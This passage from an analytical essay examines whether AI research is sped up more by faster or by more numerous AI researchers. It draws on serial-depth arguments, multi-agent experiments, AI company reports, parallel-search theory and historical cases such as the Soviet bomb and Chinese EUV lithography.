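Either study would reveal more about coordination than about serial depth. A NanoGPT training run takes minutes, so agents can try one idea after another many times a day. Researchers who need a two-month training run to test an idea can make only six successive attempts a year, so a ceiling measured on the small model could be far too high for them.

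## Do more AI researchers, or faster ones, shorten the path?

The growth models in the previous section treat research effort as one quantity, so running 50 times as many AI researchers and running the same researchers 50 times as fast both count as 50 times the effort. But extra researchers only leave each one with less to do. Shortening a critical path, where each step depends on the one before, requires faster thinking, as in the earlier example of the twelve derivations.

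Suppose a step consists of nine days of thinking followed by a one-day experiment. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, it takes 0.18 days and the whole step takes 1.18 days, a speedup of about 8.5 times. Even instant thinking would speed up the step only 10 times, because the experiment still takes a day.

A faster thinker also loses more thinking time during the same wait. To a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a two-month training run feels like more than eight years.

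Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a similar distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He used "serial causal depth" to mean the number of steps of cause and effect that follow one another. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but each still thinks with neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second and has to wait for a colleague's result before building on it. This growth has therefore added much more parallel work than serial depth. If depth is what limits science, the modest returns from adding human scientists are a poor guide to what faster minds could do.

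Computer chips switch millions of times as fast as neurons fire, but an AI system doesn't think millions of times as fast as a person, because it performs a huge number of operations for every word it produces.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Nobody has yet run an AI company with researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland suggest estimating the gain from such speed by imagining slower researchers. They describe three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

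| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Similar to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

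AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a week. Since AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is similar to NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, it should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the post's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be severely hampered but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why.

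One possible explanation is that adding staff brings diminishing returns. The post allows for this by making NormalCorp's workforce only five times larger than SlowCorp's, but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger than NormalCorp's. With a parallelization penalty of 0.7 for the first increase and a much harsher 0.3 for the second, each increase multiplies progress by slightly more than three.

The post considers several other reasons why the two changes might not match. A week may be an unnaturally short time for people, who need days to get started on a project. The first few exceptional researchers may matter more than additional ones, so that SlowCorp loses more without its best staff than AutomatedCorp gains from having only the best. A company may also have balanced its spending between staff and computers, like a farmer with the right amount of water for a field. Removing 99% of the water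 would ruin the crop, but adding 100 times as much would hardly improve it.

The post's reply to the last objection is that computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 or so years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, and remained useful throughout. The post also imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do. To them, SlowCorp would be an ordinary company, and they could use the same argument about balance to conclude that thinking at human speed would bring little benefit. Unless we have specific evidence that returns fall sharply just above human speed, we should expect gains from faster thinking similar to those the aliens would get from reaching our speed.

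Commenters disputed the evidence from computing power. One suggested that the bottleneck is the number of experiments with models close to the largest size, which may have grown very little because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips. The reply was that AI researchers could work on smaller models. Using 1,000 times less training computation would set them back by slightly more than four years of progress in algorithms, which very fast research might soon recover. The commenter accepted that this might work, but doubted that experiments on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to the methods later used to train models to reason and use tools.

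Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in a week. If researchers had always been that slow, they would have developed different methods, such as spreading each training run over far more chips so that it finishes in a day. SlowCorp as described would probably fail because its methods suit a different company, so its failure would be weak evidence about the value of fast thought.

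More important for critical paths, the post tells readers to ignore any difference in how long a training run can last. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp's 50 years would allow a five-year training run, but the company it represents would have only a tenth of a calendar year to finish it. The estimate of 20 therefore includes the value of better, faster and more numerous researchers, but not the time limits on individual experiments.

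### Would a toy dependency graph help?

A third commenter thought people were relying on conflicting intuitions about the shape of the dependency graph. Those who pictured it as deep and narrow expected almost no speedup, while those who pictured it as wide, with ways around every slow step, expected a speedup of perhaps five times. The commenter proposed building simple models of these graphs. Greenblatt doubted such models would add much, though he thought models of how well AIs coordinate might be useful.

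Suppose a programme has 1,000 steps, each requiring nine days of thinking and a one-day experiment, and every researcher finishes one step before starting another. In one version, each step depends on the one before it. In the other, the steps are divided into ten successive stages of 100, and steps within a stage do not depend on one another.

| Researchers | Single chain (days) | Ten stages (days) |
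|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10, thinking 50 times as fast | 1,180 | 118 |
| 500, thinking 50 times as fast | 1,180 | 11.8 |

Employing 50 times as many researchers gives no speedup on the chain and a tenfold speedup on the stages, while faster thought gives an 8.5-fold speedup on both. The value of extra researchers therefore depends on the shape of the graph, and the value of faster thought depends on how much of each step is an experiment. Greenblatt pointed out in the discussion that, with a parallelization penalty of 0.4, AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff is worth only as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp also has a 50-fold increase in speed. On these figures, the width of the graph affects the smaller of the two advantages.

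But a toy graph's results follow entirely from the shape and step times that its builder chose. To learn which version resembles AI research, someone would have to trace real dependencies, as Trammell proposed doing with the improvements to NanoGPT.

### Problems that have to be solved in order

Thinking can require steps that must be done in order, and extra copies of an AI researcher cannot shorten that sequence. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. Several people can fill in different squares of the easy puzzles at the same time. In the hard puzzle, each square depends on others, so more people do not help, even if the total amount of work is the same.

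Their formal definition uses circuits of simple logic gates. A problem of size N counts as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of N, and whose depth grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of N. For N = 1 million, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so the depth might be about 20, or about 400 if it grows with the square of the logarithm. A problem that no such circuit can solve is inherently serial.

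One hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more computing steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. It combines proved results with conjectures.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Predicting some simple grid patterns, such as one called Rule 110, is as hard to parallelise as any problem an ordinary computer can solve efficiently | Proved |
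| At least one problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently is inherently serial | Widely believed but unproved |
| A Transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed depth if it answers in a single pass | Proved |
| Answering mathematical questions in general is inherently serial | Hypothesis |

A Transformer can do more steps in sequence than its fixed depth allows in one pass if it writes out its reasoning, because each new word can depend on all the previous ones. If the conjectures are right, one copy that reasons for a long time can therefore solve problems that no practical number of copies could solve by answering immediately.

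However, more steps do not always add depth. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which most image generators use, gain no such power from repeating their procedure, even thousands of times, if the network inside them has a fixed depth.

Rule 110 shows how width can replace depth, and why this soon becomes impractical. It updates a row of black or white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A cell's colour ten rows later therefore depends on 21 cells in the present row. A table listing the result for all 2^21 patterns of those cells, about two million, would let a computer jump ten rows at a time. A table for jumping 20 rows would need about two trillion entries, and one for jumping 100 rows would need more than 10^60.

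Liu and colleagues also argue that predicting the motion of many particles is inherently serial, because an arrangement of colliding billiard balls can carry out any computation. This suggests that adding processors would not always speed up the simulation of a physical system. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and they acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will stand usually doesn't need the position of every atom in it.

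The theory also counts steps but not the time they take, and a computer can finish a million successive steps in a millisecond. Complexity theory makes it plausible that some research has to happen in order, but it gives no estimate of how many laboratory experiments a new technology needs.

### Ten thousand agents on one theorem

The best-known test of a very large team of AI agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September 2026. The equations describe how fluids move, and the solution showed that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The run used 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents. Patel converts this to about 4,000 years of full-time human thought.

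That is an average of 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 a second. By Patel's conversion, each agent did nearly five months of full-time human work in under four days, about nine times as fast as a person working around the clock. No line of reasoning could last longer than the run, so if all the agents worked at about the average speed, getting from existing mathematics to the proof took the equivalent of at most about five months of successive human thought. The agents did the other 4,000 years of work in parallel.

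The model had learned from the existing literature, so its starting point matters. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI took the same broad approach as Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had announced solutions to three closely related problems the night before. Buckmaster wrote that almost nobody else was using this approach. The pair had done their work in about a month with the help of a language model. This suggests that the remaining chain of steps was short and that too few people had been working through it.

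It is less clear that the run needed 10,000 agents. At the same speed, a single agent would take a century to produce 130 billion tokens, but it might need fewer, because a team repeats some of its work and spends tokens on messages. Brown told Patel that using many agents is less efficient than letting one think for longer, since none of them has all the information, but that people don't want to wait three years for an answer. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. He attributed the result mainly to the strength of the model, and less than 10% of it to the use of multiple agents.

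Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated the parallelization penalty for teams of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at between 0.5 and 0.7. If the same range held for the Navier–Stokes team, which is a large extrapolation, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and just over six years, and 1,000 agents between 12 and 18 days. Using 10,000 agents instead of 1,000 would have saved one or two weeks.

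### What controlled studies find

A team of agents can do better than a single agent merely because it uses more computing power, so a fair comparison must give both the same amount. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares them this way across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a lead agent that checked the others' work, some exchanged messages as equals, some did both, and some worked without communicating.

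The results depended strongly on the task. On a test of financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions, teams with a lead agent scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web searches, teams of equals scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each action had to satisfy conditions set by earlier ones, every team design scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

A dependency graph alone would not predict that loss, because extra workers on a serial task should just be idle. But the agents in this study shared a fixed budget of computation, so each had less for its own reasoning, and their messages left out information that a single agent would have kept. Teams also amplified errors, by the researchers' measure 17.2 times when the agents never communicated and 4.4 times when they had a lead agent. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already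 succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Other studies also found that sharing information is difficult. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that, in tests of four models on reasoning problems, a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team with the same computing budget. Teams did better when the experimenters had badly corrupted the text, because dividing it up helped the agents find the relevant parts. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees only part of a flag and the group has to name the country. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups, where more agents supported the wrong answer as well as the right one.

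In another experiment, four agents had to make a decision. The evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong choice, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one (Anthropic, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026; summarised in Azhar and Warren, *Why one AI is better than four*, 2026). With most models, teams chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. But teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right about 85% of the time, so this weakness may not last.

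Developers have also begun to train agents to work together. *s$^3$* (2026) trains agents that can message any teammate and organise themselves in any way. The trained teams divided up a search well enough to beat the best result from the same number of agents working alone, and they still worked when the team was larger than in training. *AutoSwarm* (2026) assigns responsibilities automatically and tracks which tasks depend on others. It raised the success rate on long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models. Penalties measured on untrained or badly organised teams may therefore overstate the penalties for later teams.

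### Is a team faster or more capable?

In an October 2026 review of this evidence, Ramez Naam distinguishes between solving problems faster and solving harder ones. Naam finds that teams of agents are useful mainly for speed, and that their gains on harder problems grow logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly. With logarithmic returns, if going from one agent to 10 adds five points to a score, going from 10 to 100 adds another five.

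Eth and Davidson assume much larger gains in their model of a software explosion. So do Alan Chan and colleagues in another model Naam cites, where doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If the rate of progress were instead proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.1, doubling the rate would take 1,024 times as many researchers.

These figures are hard to compare directly because a test score doesn't measure the rate of progress. A model that already solves 60% of a set of problems cannot double its score, however many copies work on them. A team that reaches the same score in less time has shortened a step, even if it can't solve any new problems.

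In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which Understanding AI describes, the benefit of adding more agents depended on the time limit. The largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of ten and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. The extra 70 or 90 agents therefore produced good results sooner but made little difference to the final scores.

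Some evidence also suggests that teams can do what individuals can't. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents outscored single agents on certain tests, even when the single agents had ample time and computing power, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. These were only a few examples, but much AI research has the same features.

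### What AI companies report about their own pace

AI companies now run many agents alongside their researchers, so their records are the closest thing to a real test of AutomatedCorp. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the amount of work agents did each day rose from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days, and staff said that the key ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people.

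Experiments have increased much less than this activity. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Agents use tokens for many things besides experiments, so the gap doesn't measure wasted effort. But one would expect such a gap if researchers had plenty of help with code and too few chips to run it on. OpenAI has cautioned that the availability of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures of activity.

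The evidence on overall pace is mixed. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The first figure is about 17% higher, but the periods differ, and growing computing power contributed to both. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help has offset this. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI helping to build better AI would have to be five to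 ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Brown expects experiments to remain the main constraint. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Brown thinks mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, whereas many steps in machine-learning research have to wait for a model to finish training. He considers even a threefold speedup enormous and does not rule out anything from 50% to tenfold, but he does not expect research to become 100 times as fast overnight.

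A threefold speedup and the SlowCorp post's 20-fold speedup imply different amounts of time spent waiting for experiments. If researchers think 50 times as fast and nothing else changes, research goes three times as fast when experiments take up 32% of the critical path, ten times as fast when they take up 8%, and 20 times as fast when they take up 3%. An AI company could estimate this share from its own records by tracing the experiments that led to a successful improvement and comparing their running time with the time researchers spent deciding what to do next.

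## Can planning, simulation and parallel guesses remove steps?

When researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, faster thinking helps mainly by reducing the number of experiments that must be done one after another. Researchers can test more options at once, start later steps before earlier results arrive, calculate a result instead of measuring it, or design a device before anyone has the tools to build it. Each method saves time by adding work, much of which may be wasted. A huge population of AI researchers could tolerate a lot of wasted work, so the important factor is how fast the amount of work grows with each step removed.

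### Testing more options at once

Suppose an engineer wants to find the lowest of a million furnace settings that will melt a new alloy. She works in rounds, running a batch of tests in parallel and seeing all the results before choosing the next batch. With one test per round, she tries the middle of the remaining range and needs 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. With 99 evenly spaced tests per round, each round narrows the range a hundredfold, so she needs only three. In general, k rounds of m tests are enough to search (m + 1)^k settings.

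| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

If a round takes a week, running 99 tests at a time instead of one saves 17 weeks but takes about 15 times as many tests in total. Saving an 18th week multiplies that total by nearly seven, and finishing in a single week multiplies it by a further 500.

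A melting point is easy to find because each test rules out every setting on one side of it. Researchers usually have several things to adjust, so each test rules out much less. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (Brânzei and Li, 2021) gives formulas for how many tests it takes to find a local optimum, a combination of settings that no small adjustment would improve. The next table applies these formulas to three controls with 1,000 settings each, or a billion combinations. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are rough.

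| Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion |
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 32,000 (one test at a time) | 32,000 |

Three rounds take about 50 times as many tests as working one at a time, but they replace 32,000 successive steps. With six controls, three rounds take about a million times as many tests.

With a very large number of controls, parallel tests may not help at all. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have sharp creases. It proves that for some of these surfaces, making many tests per round gets a searcher no closer in the same number of rounds than making one test per round, even if the number of tests per round grows as a fixed power of the number of controls. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) extends the question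 to surfaces with many hills and hollows. According to the summary of that work in *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs* (2026), a fixed number of rounds is enough when there are few controls.

Researchers can save many more rounds if they accept a good answer instead of the best one. Suppose a city is choosing sites for pollution sensors, and each new sensor adds less information when others are already nearby. The obvious method is to add sites one at a time, always picking the best one left. This guarantees about 63% of the best possible value. *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives a method that guarantees nearly as much, and its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible sites. But Li and Liu (2020) proved in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*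 that the number of rounds must rise steeply as the guarantee approaches 63%.

Unreliable results do not always require many rounds either. Suppose a clinic compares several treatments on T patients and wants as few of them as possible to receive an inferior one. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that, with a number of batches proportional to log T, the clinic can do as well, to within a constant factor, as if it reconsidered after every patient. It needs nearly that many batches to do so. For a million patients, the natural logarithm is about 14. If the clinic cares only about the worst case, about log log T batches are enough, according to earlier work that *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) describes. For a million patients, log log T is below 3. Real trials often allow far fewer than log T batches, which is why *Batched bandit problems* (2015) studies designs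 with two, three or four.

All these theorems assume that researchers can list the options before they start. The engineer can list furnace settings, but not the experiments she will think of only after an unexpected result.

### Starting before the result is known

Researchers can also begin the next step while the current one is still running. Suppose each experiment has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. A laboratory with enough staff can start all ten now and keep only the relevant one. Looking two steps ahead takes 100 branches, three steps takes 1,000, and ten steps takes ten billion. A thousandfold increase in staff therefore makes this chain of experiments about four times as fast, and a ten-billionfold increase makes it about 11 times as fast.

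Good prediction makes this far cheaper. Instead of following every branch, the laboratory can follow only the most likely one. If it runs ten experiments at once, the current one and nine that rest on successive predictions, the average number of useful experiments is

1 + p + p^2 + ... + p^9,

where p is the chance that each prediction is right.

| Chance that each prediction is right | Steps completed per round with ten experiments |
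|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.5 |
| 99% | 9.6 |

The laboratory would complete all ten steps if it followed every branch, but it would need about 1.1 billion experiments. With predictions that are right 90% of the time, it would complete two thirds as many steps with ten experiments. It could also follow the two most likely results at each step. If one of the two is right 95% of the time, eight branches would cover the next three steps, with an 86% chance that the right branch is among them.

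When a program reaches a branch that depends on an unfinished calculation, a computer processor routinely starts on the more likely path and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. In research, however, experiments with predictable results tend to be the least informative. A laboratory that can predict a result 99% of the time may not need to wait for it anyway, and after a surprising result it has to go back to where it guessed wrong.

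Guessing also helps only when the next step needs information from the current one, rather than a material or machine that the current one will produce. In the Manhattan Project, Leslie Groves could order the plutonium works before the first chain reaction because he was waiting only for information, but Los Alamos could not study reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had produced it.

### Calculating instead of testing

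A simulation can replace an experiment if researchers trust it enough to act on the answer. Logic circuits like Arthur and Polak's are the ideal case, because the calculation is exact. The flow of air over a wing is much harder to calculate, but aircraft makers have decades of experience with it.

Boeing tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, which entered service in 1982. Boeing (2003) expected to test no more than a dozen for the aircraft that became the 787, because engineers could first simulate designs and then build models of only the most promising ones. A presentation by Boeing (2008) gives the totals as 77 wings for the 767 and 11 for the 787.

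The engineers still had to do a lot of physical testing. Boeing (2004) described a second round of wind-tunnel tests, at four sites in the United States and England, before the company settled the aircraft's shape. Some of the tests covered low speeds, at which the flaps and other movable surfaces used for take-off and landing complicate the airflow. In 2011, the year the 787 entered service, Boeing was still using the Jaguar supercomputer to check its simulations of take-off and landing (OLCF, *Boeing Uses Jaguar to Validate Aircraft Modeling Applications*, 2011). A chart of the 787's design tasks, included in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, showed that simulation had only partly taken over some of them.

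A simulation can replace tests only after enough tests have shown that it is reliable. One example is the simulation of flutter, a vibration in which the airflow and a bending wing reinforce each other. Boeing (2009) noted that engineers had few validated methods for simulating flutter and very little data from high-speed tests to check them against. The tests were expensive and took a long time to design, and a new kind of wing or material may require more of them.

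The sevenfold reduction measures the amount of work, not the time it took. Boeing tested four wing designs in its first round of high-speed tests for the 787, and designs in the same round can be tested without waiting for each other's results. If the company tested the 767's wings in larger batches, it may have needed no more rounds for 77 wings than for 11. The 787 took about seven and a half years from launch to its first passengers, compared with about four for the 767. Most of the delay came from problems with suppliers and assembly, which better wing simulations could not have prevented.

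### Designing before the tools exist

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed doing design work even earlier. He expected people to eventually build assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost any stable structure by positioning atoms. Engineers could design things to make with assemblers before assemblers existed, because they already knew the relevant physical laws and could test many designs on computers. Drexler called this design-ahead. When the tools arrived, the designs would be ready, and technology would advance in a sudden burst.

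Suppose ten generations of tools must follow one another, and each takes three years to design and two years to build and test. The sequence takes 50 years. If engineers could design all ten generations in the first three years, it would take 23. If designing ahead also revealed a way to build a late generation directly with early tools, they could skip the generations in between and save even more time.

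A complicated design can work even when it is first built long after it was drawn. Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator with thousands of parts, in the late 1840s but never built it. London's Science Museum finished the calculating section in 1991, and it worked. But the design used gears and levers, whose behaviour Babbage knew well from machines he had already made.

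The obvious objection is that errors accumulate when nobody can test the parts. If a plan has 20 steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.9^20, or 12%. A single mistake may be easy to repair if the other 19 steps do not depend on it. But if each step builds on the one before, the first mistake makes every later step unusable, and on average only about the first eight steps are usable.

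In his later books, *Nanosystems* (1992) and *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler answers this with a method he calls exploratory engineering. An ordinary engineer has to produce a device good enough to sell, while an exploratory engineer only has to show that some device of a certain kind would work. She can therefore choose parts whose behaviour is easy to calculate, even if better ones might exist, and allow wide safety margins. For example, if a part's strength is uncertain by a factor of two, she assumes the lower figure. She can also keep several designs for the same function.

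These precautions improve the odds considerably. If margins raise the chance that each step is right from 90% to 99%, all 20 steps are right 82% of the time. Two independent designs for each step, each with a 90% chance of working, also give 82%, and three give 98%. As with rival research teams, however, extra designs help this much only if they do not share a mistaken assumption.

Margins also protect better against a wrong estimate than against a problem nobody anticipated. The plutonium gun at Los Alamos was in effect a design-ahead, and a margin would have saved it only by allowing for five times the spontaneous fission measured in the early samples.

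Changes in Drexler's own proposal support both sides. In *Engines of Creation* he pictured assemblers that could also copy themselves. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, later analysis by Drexler and others found that microscopic self-copying machines were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. The analysts found this problem without building anything, and the general goal survived because there was another way to pursue it. But any detailed designs for self-copying assemblers would have lost much of their value. In a later edition of the book, Drexler adds that a misreading of his original picture made the subject taboo in the United States for a decade.

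Drexler has continued to expect that such manufacturing could spread "at the speed of new digital media". *My Critique Of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, compares this to a helicopter that picks up hikers and sets them down in a distant valley. Technology usually moves more like hikers on foot, who have to cross the ground in between. Countries that develop a technology after someone else has done so offer a way to test how much of the intermediate work can be saved by knowing the route.

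### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian says that Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
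| Start of the crash programme | September 1942 | August 1945 |
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First plutonium bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| Months from start to chain reaction | 2 to 3 | 16 |
| Months from chain reaction to test | 31 | 32 |

The Soviet physicists already had a design that worked, but their programme took four years, while the Americans needed less than three from the time Groves took charge. Even after their first chain reaction, the Soviets were no faster than the Americans had been.

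Espionage removed some steps. Fuchs told the Soviet physicists about spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium, so they did not spend time on a plutonium gun. They could not have discovered the problem themselves because they had no plutonium to measure. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research, wrote that intelligence had let them bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). But secrecy reduced the benefit, because Kurchatov could not reveal his sources. He suggested promising ideas, and his colleagues then did their own research on them.

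Documents could not supply the materials for a bomb. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Earlier that year, Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The first Soviet plutonium production reactor later had to shut down for a year. The enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so the Soviet Union could not start with the simpler uranium bomb. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

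Estimates of how much time espionage saved are fairly consistent. *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY* reported that Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's review of Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without intelligence. According to the CIA, American analysts with little evidence had predicted in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. If the review is right, espionage saved two or three years out of six or seven.

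This does not isolate the value of knowing that a bomb was possible. Everyone knew that after Hiroshima, and the American government had published an official account of its methods. The Soviet Union was also recovering from a war that had killed some 26 million of its people, so a richer country might have moved much faster. Still, Soviet physicists had more than design-ahead could have given them, because they knew the design had worked. They then spent most of four years obtaining uranium, building reactors and making plutonium. Design-ahead would leave the same kind of work to do, though better machines might do it faster.

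Intelligence about a rival's work can also be misleading. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about an American idea for a hydrogen bomb, the "classical Super". The Soviet leadership set up two groups but showed the information to only one. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. Both countries eventually abandoned the classical Super.

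### China's lithography machines

China is trying to reproduce extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which took ASML and its partners decades to develop. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

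The team can start with the light source that succeeded, lasers fired at droplets of tin. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components, and the project buys second-hand parts from older machines. The optics are the main weakness. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which needs months to make them, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. As with Soviet plutonium, the team knows what it needs but still has to do the difficult work of making it.

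Chinese companies have since announced other prototypes. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the start-up Langdao Silex expects to sell its light source within three to five years. The source's performance falls far short of what a chip factory needs, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) describes the plans of another company, EUVIC Optics, which raised about $7 million in November to develop a light source that uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide lasers. Its chief executive said the prototype could already help with inspecting chips for defects and developing resists. Even a weak source can therefore allow other parts of the work to start before a full machine exists.

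Forecasts depend on the milestone chosen. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) forecasts when Chinese EUV machines will enter large-scale commercial use, which requires years of cooperation with chipmakers after the first working chips. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*, analysts at the bank UBS compared patents and judged that China is about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML reached volume production.

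| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial use | Late 2030s |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's machines | Probably not before 2036 |

If China took the same 15 years as ASML from the stage that UBS describes, it would reach volume production in 2041, only a few years after the late 2030s date that Low and colleagues forecast. But they based their forecast on ASML's own history, so it is not independent evidence of how much time a latecomer saves. China need not repeat ASML's years of weak funding or its five failed or rejected light sources. However, ASML could buy from about 5,100 suppliers, while export controls force China to develop many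 of the same components itself.

China's progress with an older technology shows how long the last stages can take. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion lithography machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and a layer of water, in July 2026. ASML's customers had been using such machines for well over a decade. James (2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

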